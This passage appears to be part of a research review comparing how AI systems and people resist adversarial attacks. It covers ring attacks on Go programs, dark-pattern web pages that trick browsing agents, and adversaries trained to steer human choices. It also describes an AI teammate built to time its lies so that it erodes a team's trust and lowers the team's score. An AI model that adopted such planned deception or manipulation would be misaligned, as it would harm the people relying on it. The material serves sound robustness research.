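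The final program lost only a few per cent of its games against adversaries from earlier rounds. But the last adversary, which had trained against this final program, won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. All the adversaries attacked rings, but with different arrangements of stones in and around them. Learning to handle one arrangement did not reliably prepare the program for the next, though people would find them about equally easy to deal with.

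The researchers then trained a new adversary that was not used in the nine rounds. They started from a network that hadn't yet learned the ring attack, and with training it developed its own version. The new adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, with less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the defended program.

That percentage makes the defence look easier to break than it was, because most of the program's computing had gone into ordinary training before the defence began. The nine rounds added about 6,600 GPU-days, and the new adversary took 1,401, still only about a fifth as much. The defence also seems to have weakened the program's ordinary play, since the original KataGo beat it in 66 per cent of their games.

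Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues think a faster way to generate varied attacks might make the method work. Nine rounds may have been too few, but each round helped so little that many more would probably be needed.

### Changing the network

KataGo's network was convolutional at the time, so it built up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. In a 2023 comment on the essay *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer suggested that such a network learns a simple local method of counting liberties, which works for more than 99.9 per cent of groups but fails for rings. The developer was more than 70 per cent confident that this, together with a shortage of examples, was broadly the right explanation.

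To test the part about convolution, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points on the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

The original adversary had never played against this program, but still won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, an adversary won 78 per cent of games, even when the program searched 65,536 visits. That training took about 70 per cent as much computing as the program's own. These results show that a program can have the ring weakness without a convolutional network.

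### How much does searching further help?

The undefended KataGo became harder to beat as it searched more, but only gradually. The original adversary's win rate fell from 97 per cent at 4,096 visits per move to 82 per cent at a million and 72 per cent at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The table gives Tseng and colleagues' results for defended programs.

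| Program | Adversary | Adversary's wins at 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Later ring attack | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last in the series | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New adversary | 81% | 4% | – |

The last row is the most encouraging for the defence. Eight times as much search nearly eliminated the new adversary's wins, and further training hardly helped the adversary at that level of search. More search also worked well against the gift attack. An attacker who can only beat a program when it searches very little is much less of a threat, since the program's owner can usually let it search longer.

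The other rows show that search doesn't solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues compared how each program did against the adversaries and against a copy of itself that searched a fixed amount. The programs had to add more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat their copies, even though the adversaries were much worse at Go.

A likely reason is that the search depends on the same network that misjudges the ring. The network suggests which moves to examine and evaluates the positions they lead to. If it rates the ring as safe, the search has little reason to examine the moves that would save it, until the capture is close enough to find directly. Extra search therefore works better when a mistake has consequences within a few moves, as in the gift attack. (Language models that reason for longer before answering also rely on the same network throughout.)

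### Why do the programs have this weakness?

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. All the vulnerable programs learned mainly by playing against themselves, so their opponent always had the same blind spots. If a program fails to detect that a ring is in danger, its opponent also fails to detect it and doesn't attack, so the program never learns from losing a ring. In theory, some idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training may produce strategies that only work against a similar opponent.

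KataGo's creator, David Wu, puts more weight on the shortage of examples. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he explains that rings are very rare in the training games, so the network treats them like ordinary groups. Go players have a rule of thumb that an enclosed point is usually a false eye if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. The rule fails for some rings, where two eyes that look false can keep the whole group alive.

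A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggests a more specific mechanism, in which the network passes information about a partial eye from stone to stone around the ring and counts the same eye several times. Groups with two or more eyes are almost always safe, so the network would be very confident that the ring is safe. That would fit KataGo's extreme confidence just before it loses.

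To find the source of the error, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, with the ring complete in one and broken in the other. A small part of the 26th layer responded very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers showed no comparable difference. Training against the attack changed the same part of the network, so that part probably plays some role in the mistake, but nobody has worked out what it computes.

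Self-play and rare examples could both explain why KataGo had never learned about rings, but not fully why it kept failing after it had trained on them. Wu argues that the details of a position can combine in too many ways. The groups can differ in size, liberties and eyes, and three or four groups may be involved at once. People often grasp the general principle from a few examples, whereas the network seems to need examples of most combinations. The transformer experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because that program also learned by self-play and used a neural network.

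Training a program differently would be a better test. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that use a varied population of opponents, or that aim directly for a strategy nobody can exploit, as the program DeepNash did for the board game Stratego. If such a program had no trouble with rings, self-play would be the likely cause of the weakness, but if it had the same weakness, the cause would more likely be how neural networks generalise.

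### KataGo in 2026

Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly, but considers the underlying problem unsolved because some unusual combination of ring and surroundings will probably still defeat the network.

The KataGo project released its first official version with transformer networks in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in late August. Its highest-rated network is now a transformer. Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against these networks, so their robustness is unknown.

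The earlier transformer's failure is a reason to doubt that the new design will be enough on its own, but it is a poor guide to how well the new networks will do, because that program was much weaker than KataGo and had no training on ring positions. Tseng and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment with ResTNet, which combines convolutional and transformer layers. ResTNet handled a set of known ring positions better than an ordinary convolutional network, but still got some wrong. Known positions are an easier test than a new adversary. KataGo's earlier defences worked against known attacks, but each new adversary still beat them.

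### Would a human master resist such an attack?

Nobody has trained a comparable adversary against human masters. Amateurs beat the adversaries described above, but those adversaries had learned to exploit programs. Using them against people was a transfer attack, like showing people pictures designed to fool a classifier.

Training an attack directly against a person would be impractical. By Tseng and colleagues' figures, the extra training for their May 2024 attack used about 53 million positions. At 300 positions per game, that is nearly 180,000 games, which would take a master playing three a day more than 160 years.

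The master would also learn between games. The researchers attacked a fixed copy of each program, which could lose to the same trick thousands of times without changing. A person who lost a large ring once or twice would start to watch for the trick. Some of the human advantage may therefore come from this learning rather than from having fewer initial weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues suggest giving programs a similar ability by updating them while an attacker is still looking for an exploit.

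Programs beat masters in ordinary games by playing better, so those wins don't settle the matter. The human equivalent of the ring attack would be a strategy that regularly beats a master but loses to amateurs. The closest thing in Shin's match was KataGo's second move in the first game. Shin thought the move was about a one-point mistake but said it made a month of preparation useless. But KataGo hadn't trained against Shin, and it outplayed him later in the game, so the move is very weak evidence of a human blind spot.

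A more practical experiment would be to train a network to imitate one master's published games, then train an adversary against that network. Guo and colleagues did something similar when they used a fitted model to attack a monkey's neurons. The result would depend on how closely the network copied the master's mistakes, so a failed attack would prove little. A successful one would show that human experts have weaknesses of this kind too.

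## Are people harder to deceive than AI agents?

The evidence is mixed. One large experiment found that deceptive web pages worked on AI agents about twice as often as on people, while another found no reliable difference. Attackers can also steer people by first building a model of how people choose. AI systems now persuade people better than human experts do, but persuasion is harder to score than deception because someone who changes their mind has not necessarily made a mistake.

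### Two experiments with deceptive web pages

The agents in these experiments are language models that operate a web browser for a user. Many shopping and booking sites contain dark patterns, designs that push visitors into doing something they didn't intend, such as buying insurance because the site has already ticked the box. Designers developed these tricks for people, so an agent that encounters one faces a kind of transfer attack, in the opposite direction from most of the vision experiments.

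Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, built 600 tasks on artificial websites and took another 100 from archived copies of real ones. A typical task is to buy a bouquet for under $30 from a site that has already selected premium shipping. An agent could always finish the task without falling for the trick. The researchers scored task completion and falling for the trick separately, so an agent that bought the right flowers with the unwanted shipping had done both. They also recruited 200 people online and gave them the same instructions as the agents, without warning them about dark patterns.

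The tricks worked on people in 31.0 per cent of attempts on the artificial sites and 33.4 per cent on the real ones. For the six agents, the figures were 59.6 to 78.5 per cent on the artificial sites and 55.0 to 71.4 per cent on the real ones. The agents completed nearly every task on versions of the artificial pages without the tricks, so general incompetence doesn't explain the difference. The table shows how often each kind of trick worked on the artificial sites.

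| Trick | Example | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | The site adds a product to the basket | 54.5% | 50–86% |
| Urgency | A countdown timer | 22.7% | 50–88% |
| Misdirection | A confusing double negative | 23.3% | 47–66% |
| Social proof | Dubious reviews | 17.7% | 60–94% |
| Obstruction | A subscription that is hard to cancel | 44.0% | 86–100% |
| Forced action | An unnecessary demand to create an account | 33.8% | 46–72% |

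*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) used 55 live websites instead. A browser extension inserted dark patterns into the pages as they loaded, giving 313 tasks. The researchers tested five agents and 29 people, who thought they were in a simulated shopping study. Afterwards, 25 of the 29 people said they believed the tricks had come from the websites.

People avoided the tricks 67.5 per cent of the time, and the agents 62.4 to 68.3 per cent. The overall difference between people and agents was not statistically significant. The experiment had 29 people doing 10 to 20 tasks each, so it could have missed a modest difference, but not one as large as the difference in DECEPTICON.

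### Why the results conflict

People fell for about a third of the tricks in both experiments, but the results for agents differed. The choice of language model can't explain the difference, because both experiments tested three of the same models.

| | Tricks that worked in DECEPTICON (artificial sites) | Tricks that worked in SusBench |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 31.7% |
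| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 34.0% and 37.6% (two agents) |

The artificial websites aren't the main reason either, since the agents did nearly as badly on DECEPTICON's archived copies of real sites.

A more likely reason is how much the tasks left for the agent to decide. SusBench's instructions were specific enough that an agent shouldn't need to ask a question, and many named an exact product. Its fake social proof typically promoted something the user hadn't asked for, such as a free trial, next to a button labelled "No, thanks". Agents avoided this trick at least 92 per cent of the time. Some DECEPTICON tasks instead asked for a judgement, such as buying the best air fryer, and the trick looked like evidence about which one to buy. In one example, two air fryers had the same price, and the agent picked the one with a supposed discount. It believed a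 misleading claim, but the claim was relevant to its task.

Sneaking, the trick that worked best on people in DECEPTICON, fits this explanation. It doesn't depend on the user believing a claim, and its closest equivalent in SusBench is preselection, where the site has already ticked an option. Sneaking worked on people 54.5 per cent of the time and preselection 55.9 per cent. The agents' results were also similar, at 50 to 86 per cent for sneaking and 63 to 87 per cent for preselection. The two experiments' results are therefore roughly similar for tricks that work through inattention and differ most for tricks that supply misleading information.

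The software around the model probably matters too. In DECEPTICON, GPT-5 and Gemini ran in a simple program that allowed them 15 steps per task. In SusBench, they ran in Browser Use, a more developed program that gives the model a picture of the page and a list of its clickable parts. DECEPTICON's best result also came from an agent using Browser Use, with a different model, but the tricks still worked on that agent 59.6 per cent of the time.

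Differences in scoring explain less. Guo, Wolfe and colleagues excluded attempts with no response to the trick, which removed 6.4 to 12.8 per cent of the agents' tasks and 3.5 per cent of people's. If every excluded attempt had counted as a failure, the worst agent would still have fallen for only about 45 per cent of the tricks.

They also counted it as a failure if a person or agent never clicked to reveal a hidden fee. People avoided this trick only 17.6 per cent of the time and agents at most 14.7 per cent. The results are also close for the other eight tricks, which people avoided 76 per cent of the time on average and the agents 72 to 78 per cent, so the low rates for the hidden fee aren't masking a large gap elsewhere.

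In a third experiment, *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on four purpose-built websites and found that a single dark pattern worked 41 per cent of the time, a rate between those of the other two studies. They had no human comparison group, but their result adds to the evidence that an agent's score depends heavily on the pages and tasks. Running the same people and agents on both DECEPTICON and SusBench would show how much of the conflict comes from each difference.

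### Different ways of falling for a trick

People and agents can have similar overall scores but different weaknesses. In SusBench, two agents that saw only a picture of the page avoided pop-up advertisements 65.5 per cent of the time, compared with 86.2 per cent for people and at least 93 per cent for the agents using Browser Use. Browser Use often marked the small button that closed a pop-up, making the button easier to find. But the picture-only agents avoided disguised advertisements 83.9 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people and 45 to 69 per cent for the Browser Use agents. In some cases, Browser Use had marked the fake button without including the word "Advertisement" printed above it.

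People's habits helped them with some tricks and hurt them with others. Several said they reflexively dismissed interruptions without reading them. This works against a pop-up, but a preselected option takes effect unless the visitor changes it. Agents missed preselected options and hidden fees at least as often as people did, so a person supervising an agent could easily miss the same ones.

More capable agents were often easier to trick. Cuvin and colleagues tested four sizes of the model Qwen2.5-VL and found that the tricks worked about 40 per cent of the time on the smallest and 73.7 per cent on the largest. Part of the reason is that the smallest model often didn't get far enough in a task to be tricked, so its lower rate doesn't show that it was better at resisting. It finished only 11.7 per cent of its tasks, and on more than two-fifths it neither finished nor fell for the trick.

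That explanation doesn't work as well for reasoning. When the researchers raised the reasoning limit of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), the tricks' success rate rose from 57.7 to 71.2 per cent and the share of completed tasks fell from 38.5 to 26.9 per cent. In one case with the higher limit, the agent closed a pop-up for an air fryer but later treated the advertisement as a clue that the product was good. With a limit of 256 tokens, it had dismissed the same pop-up as marketing. Reasoning effort made little difference to another model, o3.

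Warnings helped agents, but not enough to match people. Giving four of the agents definitions and examples of dark patterns lowered the tricks' average success rate from 74.7 to 62.7 per cent. Telling them exactly which kind of trick was on the page, and how to avoid it, lowered the rate to 46.1 per cent, still well above the 31 per cent for people who had received no warning.

PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes a similar weakness in a simpler setting, a game in which players choose among baskets of hidden prizes and can spend points to look inside. Researchers made one option the default, suggested it or highlighted it. The models were much more easily misled than people. The game has no web page to navigate, so problems with browser software can't be the cause.

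Overall, the evidence suggests that people are harder to deceive than agents when a trick looks like useful information, but that there is little difference when the trick depends on overlooking a box. However, the agents in DECEPTICON and SusBench used models from 2024 and 2025. Current agents are far more capable, and these results give conflicting hints about whether greater capability makes agents safer.

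### An adversary trained on human choices

Dark patterns are the same for every visitor, but Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built an attacker that learns from human behaviour and can react to each person's choices. Learning by playing against people directly would take far too many games, so they trained it against a model of people, in four steps.

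1. They collected choices from people doing a task under ordinary conditions.
2. They trained a recurrent neural network to predict each person's next choice. A recurrent network keeps an internal state, a short list of numbers that summarises what has happened so far.
3. They froze this network and trained a second network, the adversary, against it. The adversary earned a reward whenever the simulated person did what it wanted.
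4. They used the trained adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks, the first network followed each person's choices and passed its updated internal state to the adversary.

The network that models people can be written as:

$$x_t=f_\Theta(x_{t-1},a_{t-1},r_{t-1},o_t),\qquad \pi_t=\mathrm{softmax}(Wx_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the internal state at step $t$, $a_{t-1}$ the person's last choice, $r_{t-1}$ the reward for it, and $o_t$ what the person sees next. The function $f_\Theta$ and the weights $W$ are learned, and the softmax turns the result into a probability $\pi_t$ for each possible choice. Training minimises

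$$L(\Theta)=-\sum_n\sum_t\log \pi_t^n(a_t^n)$$

which is large when the network gave a low probability to what person $n$ actually chose. The networks were tiny. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* lists ten units for the task with two squares described below, eight for the reaction task and three for the investment game.

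In the task with two squares, people repeatedly chose the left or right square and saw a smiling face if they had won a cent. The adversary decided in advance which squares would pay on each turn, and tried to make people prefer a target square. Over the whole task, it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, a limit that serves much the same purpose as a perturbation budget.

People saw only the result for the square they chose, and the adversary exploited this. It first rewarded the target square until the person chose it regularly. It then assigned rewards to the other square on turns when the person was unlikely to pick it, so those rewards counted towards the 25 but nobody saw them. If the person switched, it rewarded the target more often for a while. The 157 people in this experiment chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had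 no preference.

This result depended on the model of human behaviour. The researchers trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each option from past rewards. This adversary steered Q-learning to the target 73.4 per cent of the time, but its success rate was only 58.1 per cent against the network trained on human choices. The adversary designed for people had a success rate of 55.2 per cent against Q-learning. As in vision, an attack computed on a poor model of people would have made them look much more robust.

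In the reaction task, people pressed a key when they saw a common symbol and held back when they saw a rare one, which appeared on a tenth of the 350 turns. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and had no access to people's responses. It put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but spread them out enough that people didn't become alert. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, 23 per cent more than the 9.5 made when the order was random.

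In the investment game, people received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send any part of it to a partner, played by the adversary. The experimenter tripled whatever they sent, and the partner decided how much to return. When trained to maximise its own earnings, the adversary returned a lot at first to build trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from 209 people than a partner that chose repayments at random. The same method can also steer people towards a fairer result. Another adversary, trained to make the earnings equal, left a smaller gap between itself and 155 other people than the random partner did.

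The adversaries generally did slightly better against the simulated people than against real ones. In the task with two squares, for example, the simulated people chose the target 76.4 per cent of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people whose data trained the network may have differed from those tested. The adversary may also have pushed people into situations missing from the training data, where the network predicted their behaviour badly. A more accurate model might therefore allow a stronger attack, as it did with the monkey's neurons.

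*Attractor Inversion*, a later analysis of the squares and reaction tasks, found that a network with only four units could model people's choices. It describes the attack as changing the preference people drift back towards when they receive no reward, rather than tricking them separately on each turn. It also proposes a way to check a reward schedule for this kind of covert steering.

### The same attack on language models

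In *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to four language models, with a separate network and adversary for each. Their study is therefore one of the few comparisons between people and machines that come close to the sensitivity standard. The models chose between two planets instead of two squares, with the same limit of 25 rewards for each option.

| | Chose the target before the attack | Chose the target under attack |
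|---|---|---|
| People | about 50% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

The three newer models were easy to steer because they rarely switched planets. After an unrewarded choice, people switched roughly 40 percentage points more often than those models did. Once the adversary had established a preference for one planet, it could use up the other planet's rewards with little risk that the model would switch and find them.

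In the investment game, people did worse than Gemini 1.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The adversary that maximised its own earnings took 273 units from people and 377 from GPT-3.5. Against Gemini 1.5 it earned 205 units while Gemini earned 224, slightly more than the 200 Gemini would have had by never investing. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 also finished ahead of their adversaries, mainly by investing very little. But they were just as cautious with the fair partner, so they earned less than they could have by trusting it.

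The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models. Each model's network was trained on 100 or 200 runs of the same system that the adversary later attacked, whereas the human network had to predict the choices of people who were not in its training data. An adversary trained on as many runs from one person might do better. All four models are also old, so the experiment is better evidence about the method than about current systems.

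### A deceptive teammate

In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) studied how far groups trusted an AI assistant. They put 75 university students into teams of three to answer 25 trivia questions. After discussing each question, every member divided influence points among the three people and the assistant. The team scored the points given to those with the right answer. The assistant was right 75 per cent of the time for the first ten rounds, and then began to choose when to lie.

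If the assistant gave too many wrong answers, the team would stop listening. It therefore needed to predict how trust would change, and the researchers compared two ways of doing this. The cognitive model came from an existing theory in which trust depends on a count of past successes $n_s$ and failures $n_f$. The average trust it predicts, before adjusting each person's points to the same total, is:

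$$\frac{1+w_s n_s}{2+w_s n_s+w_f n_f}$$

The weights $w_s$ and $w_f$ set how strongly people react to successes and failures. With both weights at 1, an assistant with seven right answers and three wrong ones would have a trust of 8/12, or 0.67. The learned model, a neural network, predicted the points from the team's recent results, without a theory of trust. It predicted real teams' points more accurately than the cognitive model did.

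Both versions of the assistant planned ahead to decide when to lie. When it lied, it copied the answer of the team member who had been most accurate so far, provided that person was wrong in that round. The version with the learned model clearly lowered the scores of its 13 teams. Scores also fell for the 12 teams facing the cognitive model, but not by a statistically significant amount. The difference between the two versions was statistically significant. The teams learned to distrust the assistant, but too late to avoid the damage.

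A better model of people therefore seems to have produced a better attack, though the evidence is not conclusive. The two versions pursued slightly different goals, and the one with the cognitive model planned to the end of the game while the other planned five rounds ahead. Some of the drop would also happen with any assistant that started giving more wrong answers. The study had no group whose assistant lied at random, which would have shown how much the planning added.

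The researchers then gave records of the same games to four language models, which divided the points themselves. Three did slightly worse than the human teams over the whole game, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better. The attack harmed all four. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost the most, partly because they had done best before the lying began. The models faced a transfer attack, since the assistant had planned its lies around people. The models also read the teams' discussions, so their decisions weren't fully independent of the people's.

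### Can AI persuade people better than experts can?

In the experiments so far, the attacker used rewards, page designs or wrong answers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested open argument instead in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with a non-political chat, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

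| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's extra shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had chosen the proposals themselves and prepared for about eight hours. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people assessed individually did better than the AI average. In another experiment, compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised 21.3 pence more per person for charity out of a £1 bonus, and professional canvassers raised 6.6 pence more.

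The AI systems' main advantage seems to be the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

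When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by human persuaders was no longer detectable. A single conversation therefore has a small lasting effect, but people can talk to a chatbot every day.

The results fit with other recent work. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. The Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

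### Being persuaded and being wrong

These experiments show that AI is better than people at persuading. They don't show whether people are easier to persuade than AI, which would require presenting the same arguments to both. They also don't show that people made mistakes, because a policy proposal has no correct rating, and someone who changes their mind after learning relevant facts has behaved sensibly. A person who ignored every argument would get a perfect score for resistance, much as GPT-4 protected its money by investing very little.

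The same problem affects some of the earlier results. In the task with two squares, the adversary placed the target's rewards where people were likely to find them, so preferring the target was reasonable given what they saw. The reaction task is clearer evidence of human error because pressing the key for the wrong symbol is always a mistake. Dark patterns fall in between. Paying for an unwanted extra is clearly an error, but choosing a product because of a misleading advertisement is harder to judge if the instructions only asked for the best one.

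A better measure of robustness to persuasion is whether people respond differently to true and false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that they do. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people who heard more of them were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05). This is more worrying than the size of the opinion shifts, but it doesn't prove that true and false claims have the same effect, because the researchers didn't assign them at random.

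Warnings can make people harder to persuade. In an experiment on 60 British policy issues, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated two points or more, while a label made little difference. The experiment used issues on which AI had already proved persuasive, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a little teaching about AI also helps. But a warning could make people discount accurate claims as much as false ones, which would leave them harder to persuade but no better at telling what is true.

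## Why do machines accept inputs that people reject?

Image classifiers confidently assign a vast number of pictures to classes where no person would put them, including pictures that look like television static. This is probably because researchers train classifiers to tell classes apart, not to reject pictures that belong to none of them. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli argue that this also explains why small changes to a picture can fool a network, because its classes spread so widely that every picture is close to a wrong class. Their measurements fit this idea but don't show how much larger a network's classes are than a person's, or that shrinking them would make a network robust.

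### Three older explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these errors to networks behaving almost like linear models, in which tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the output. If this is right, a single, easily computed step along the gradient should fool a network, and it often does. One of their networks misclassified 89.4 per cent of the images they altered this way.

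But multi-step attacks such as PGD work better than single-step ones, which suggests the gradient changes along the way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a more direct test. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If linearity were the cause, an image and its attacked version should be in the same region. In the test, the two were in different regions, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path in a random direction.

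Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks rely on patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people. They altered training pictures slightly so that a network assigned each one to a different class, then relabelled the pictures with those classes. The labels looked wrong to people, yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary photographs well. The alterations must therefore have contained useful information about the classes. If networks do rely on such patterns, attacks designed for one network should often work on others, since networks trained on similar pictures should find similar patterns.

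The third explanation is geometric. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied a simple artificial problem and proved an upper limit on the average distance from an input to the nearest mistake, given the classifier's error rate. In a space with many dimensions, even a very low error rate puts most inputs close to a mistake. Later proofs covered any classifier, provided that each class is spread fairly smoothly over the space of possible images. This would include a person, so the proofs predict that most pictures are also close to one that a person would misclassify.

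Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, checked whether real classes are spread that smoothly. They reduced photographs of seeds and food, and a set of AI-generated pictures, to several resolutions. For each class, they estimated the volume of a box around its pictures and wrote it as $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $n$ is the number of colour values. For the seeds, $\lambda$ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96, so each class filled a tiny part of the space, which shrank rapidly as the resolution increased. With values like these, the proofs no longer guarantee that attacks exist.

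Attacks still became easier at higher resolutions, at least when measured per pixel. For one undefended classifier, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90 per cent of the seed pictures fell about tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. But the larger pictures have 39 times as many colour values, so the Euclidean length of the whole change roughly doubled. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle whether the data or the network design is responsible.

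### Measuring everything that a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues looked at the network's classes instead of the data. They define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to it:

$$M_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D:\ p_c(x)\ge\tau\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of colour values in an image, $p_c(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$, and $\tau$ is the required confidence. This set need not be a manifold, which is a space that looks flat at close range, like the surface of a ball. *Doppelgangers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (2025) argues that the structure that perception imposes on inputs rarely matches a manifold.

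Nobody can list the members of this set, so the researchers sampled it in three steps.

1. They started from random noise, with every colour value drawn evenly between 0 and 1.
2. They changed the image a little in the direction that most increased the network's probability for the chosen class, and brought any value outside the permitted range back to its limit.
3. They repeated the second step until the probability reached $\tau$, and kept the result.

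This resembles a PGD attack without a budget. On CIFAR-10 they collected up to a million images per class for each network.

They then measured in how many directions these images varied, using the participation ratio. The calculation finds perpendicular directions along which the images vary independently, with variances $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$, and combines them:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

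If the images vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 4, 4 and 1, the ratio is $9^2/(16+16+1)$, or about 2.5, because the images vary less in the third direction. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 colour values.

| Images | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 |
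| Accepted by a network with 43% robust accuracy | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class |
| Accepted by a standard network | about 3,060 |

On ImageNet, the ratio was about 20 for photographs of a class and more than 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50, where the maximum is 150,528. Salvatore and colleagues call this difference "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each direction had only ten distinguishable steps, a 10-dimensional set would hold $10^{10}$ images and a 3,060-dimensional set would hold $10^{3060}$.

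### Why a wrong class would be nearby

To show how dimension affects distance, Salvatore and colleagues modelled a perceptual manifold as a filled ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in the space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately:

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\left(\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}}-R\right\}\right)^2$$

The first term is the distance in the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. A value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12. The random image and the ellipsoid's centre both vary this much, so the squared gap between them averages 1/6 in each direction. The second term is the distance that remains in the other $d$ directions if the ellipsoid's typical radius $R$ is too small to reach the image.

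For $d=20$, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509, which corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 22.6. For $d=3{,}060$, it is 12/6 = 2, or a distance of 1.4. The usual CIFAR-10 budget permits changes of Euclidean length up to 1.74. If the ellipsoid is wide enough for the second term to vanish, an attacker could reach the 3,060-dimensional set from a typical image but not the 20-dimensional one.

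### The test across 18 networks

If the hypothesis is right, networks with higher robust accuracy should have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, and those manifolds should be farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, ranging from undefended to some of the most robust available. Both held, although nobody had trained any of the networks to reduce the number of dimensions. A smaller test on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

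Most of the sampled images looked like noise. The exceptions came from the classes with the fewest dimensions in the most robust networks. In a network with 71 per cent robust accuracy, some samples were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer, classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Even so, the main directions of variation in the robust networks' images matched those of real photographs only slightly better than chance.

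The measured distances fit standard networks better than robust ones. The average squared distance rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest, a Euclidean distance of about 24. Distances from real photographs were only slightly shorter. A distance of 24 is about 14 times what the usual budget allows, yet attacks within the budget make the best networks misclassify about a fifth of the test pictures, not counting those they get wrong without an attack.

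However, an attack only has to push the picture across the nearest boundary, not into the middle of another class, and the network need not be confident in its wrong answer. An average distance is also a poor guide to the pictures closest to a boundary. The spread of a network's classes could therefore explain why standard networks fail on almost everything without explaining the failures that remain after adversarial training.

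### Is the comparison with people fair?

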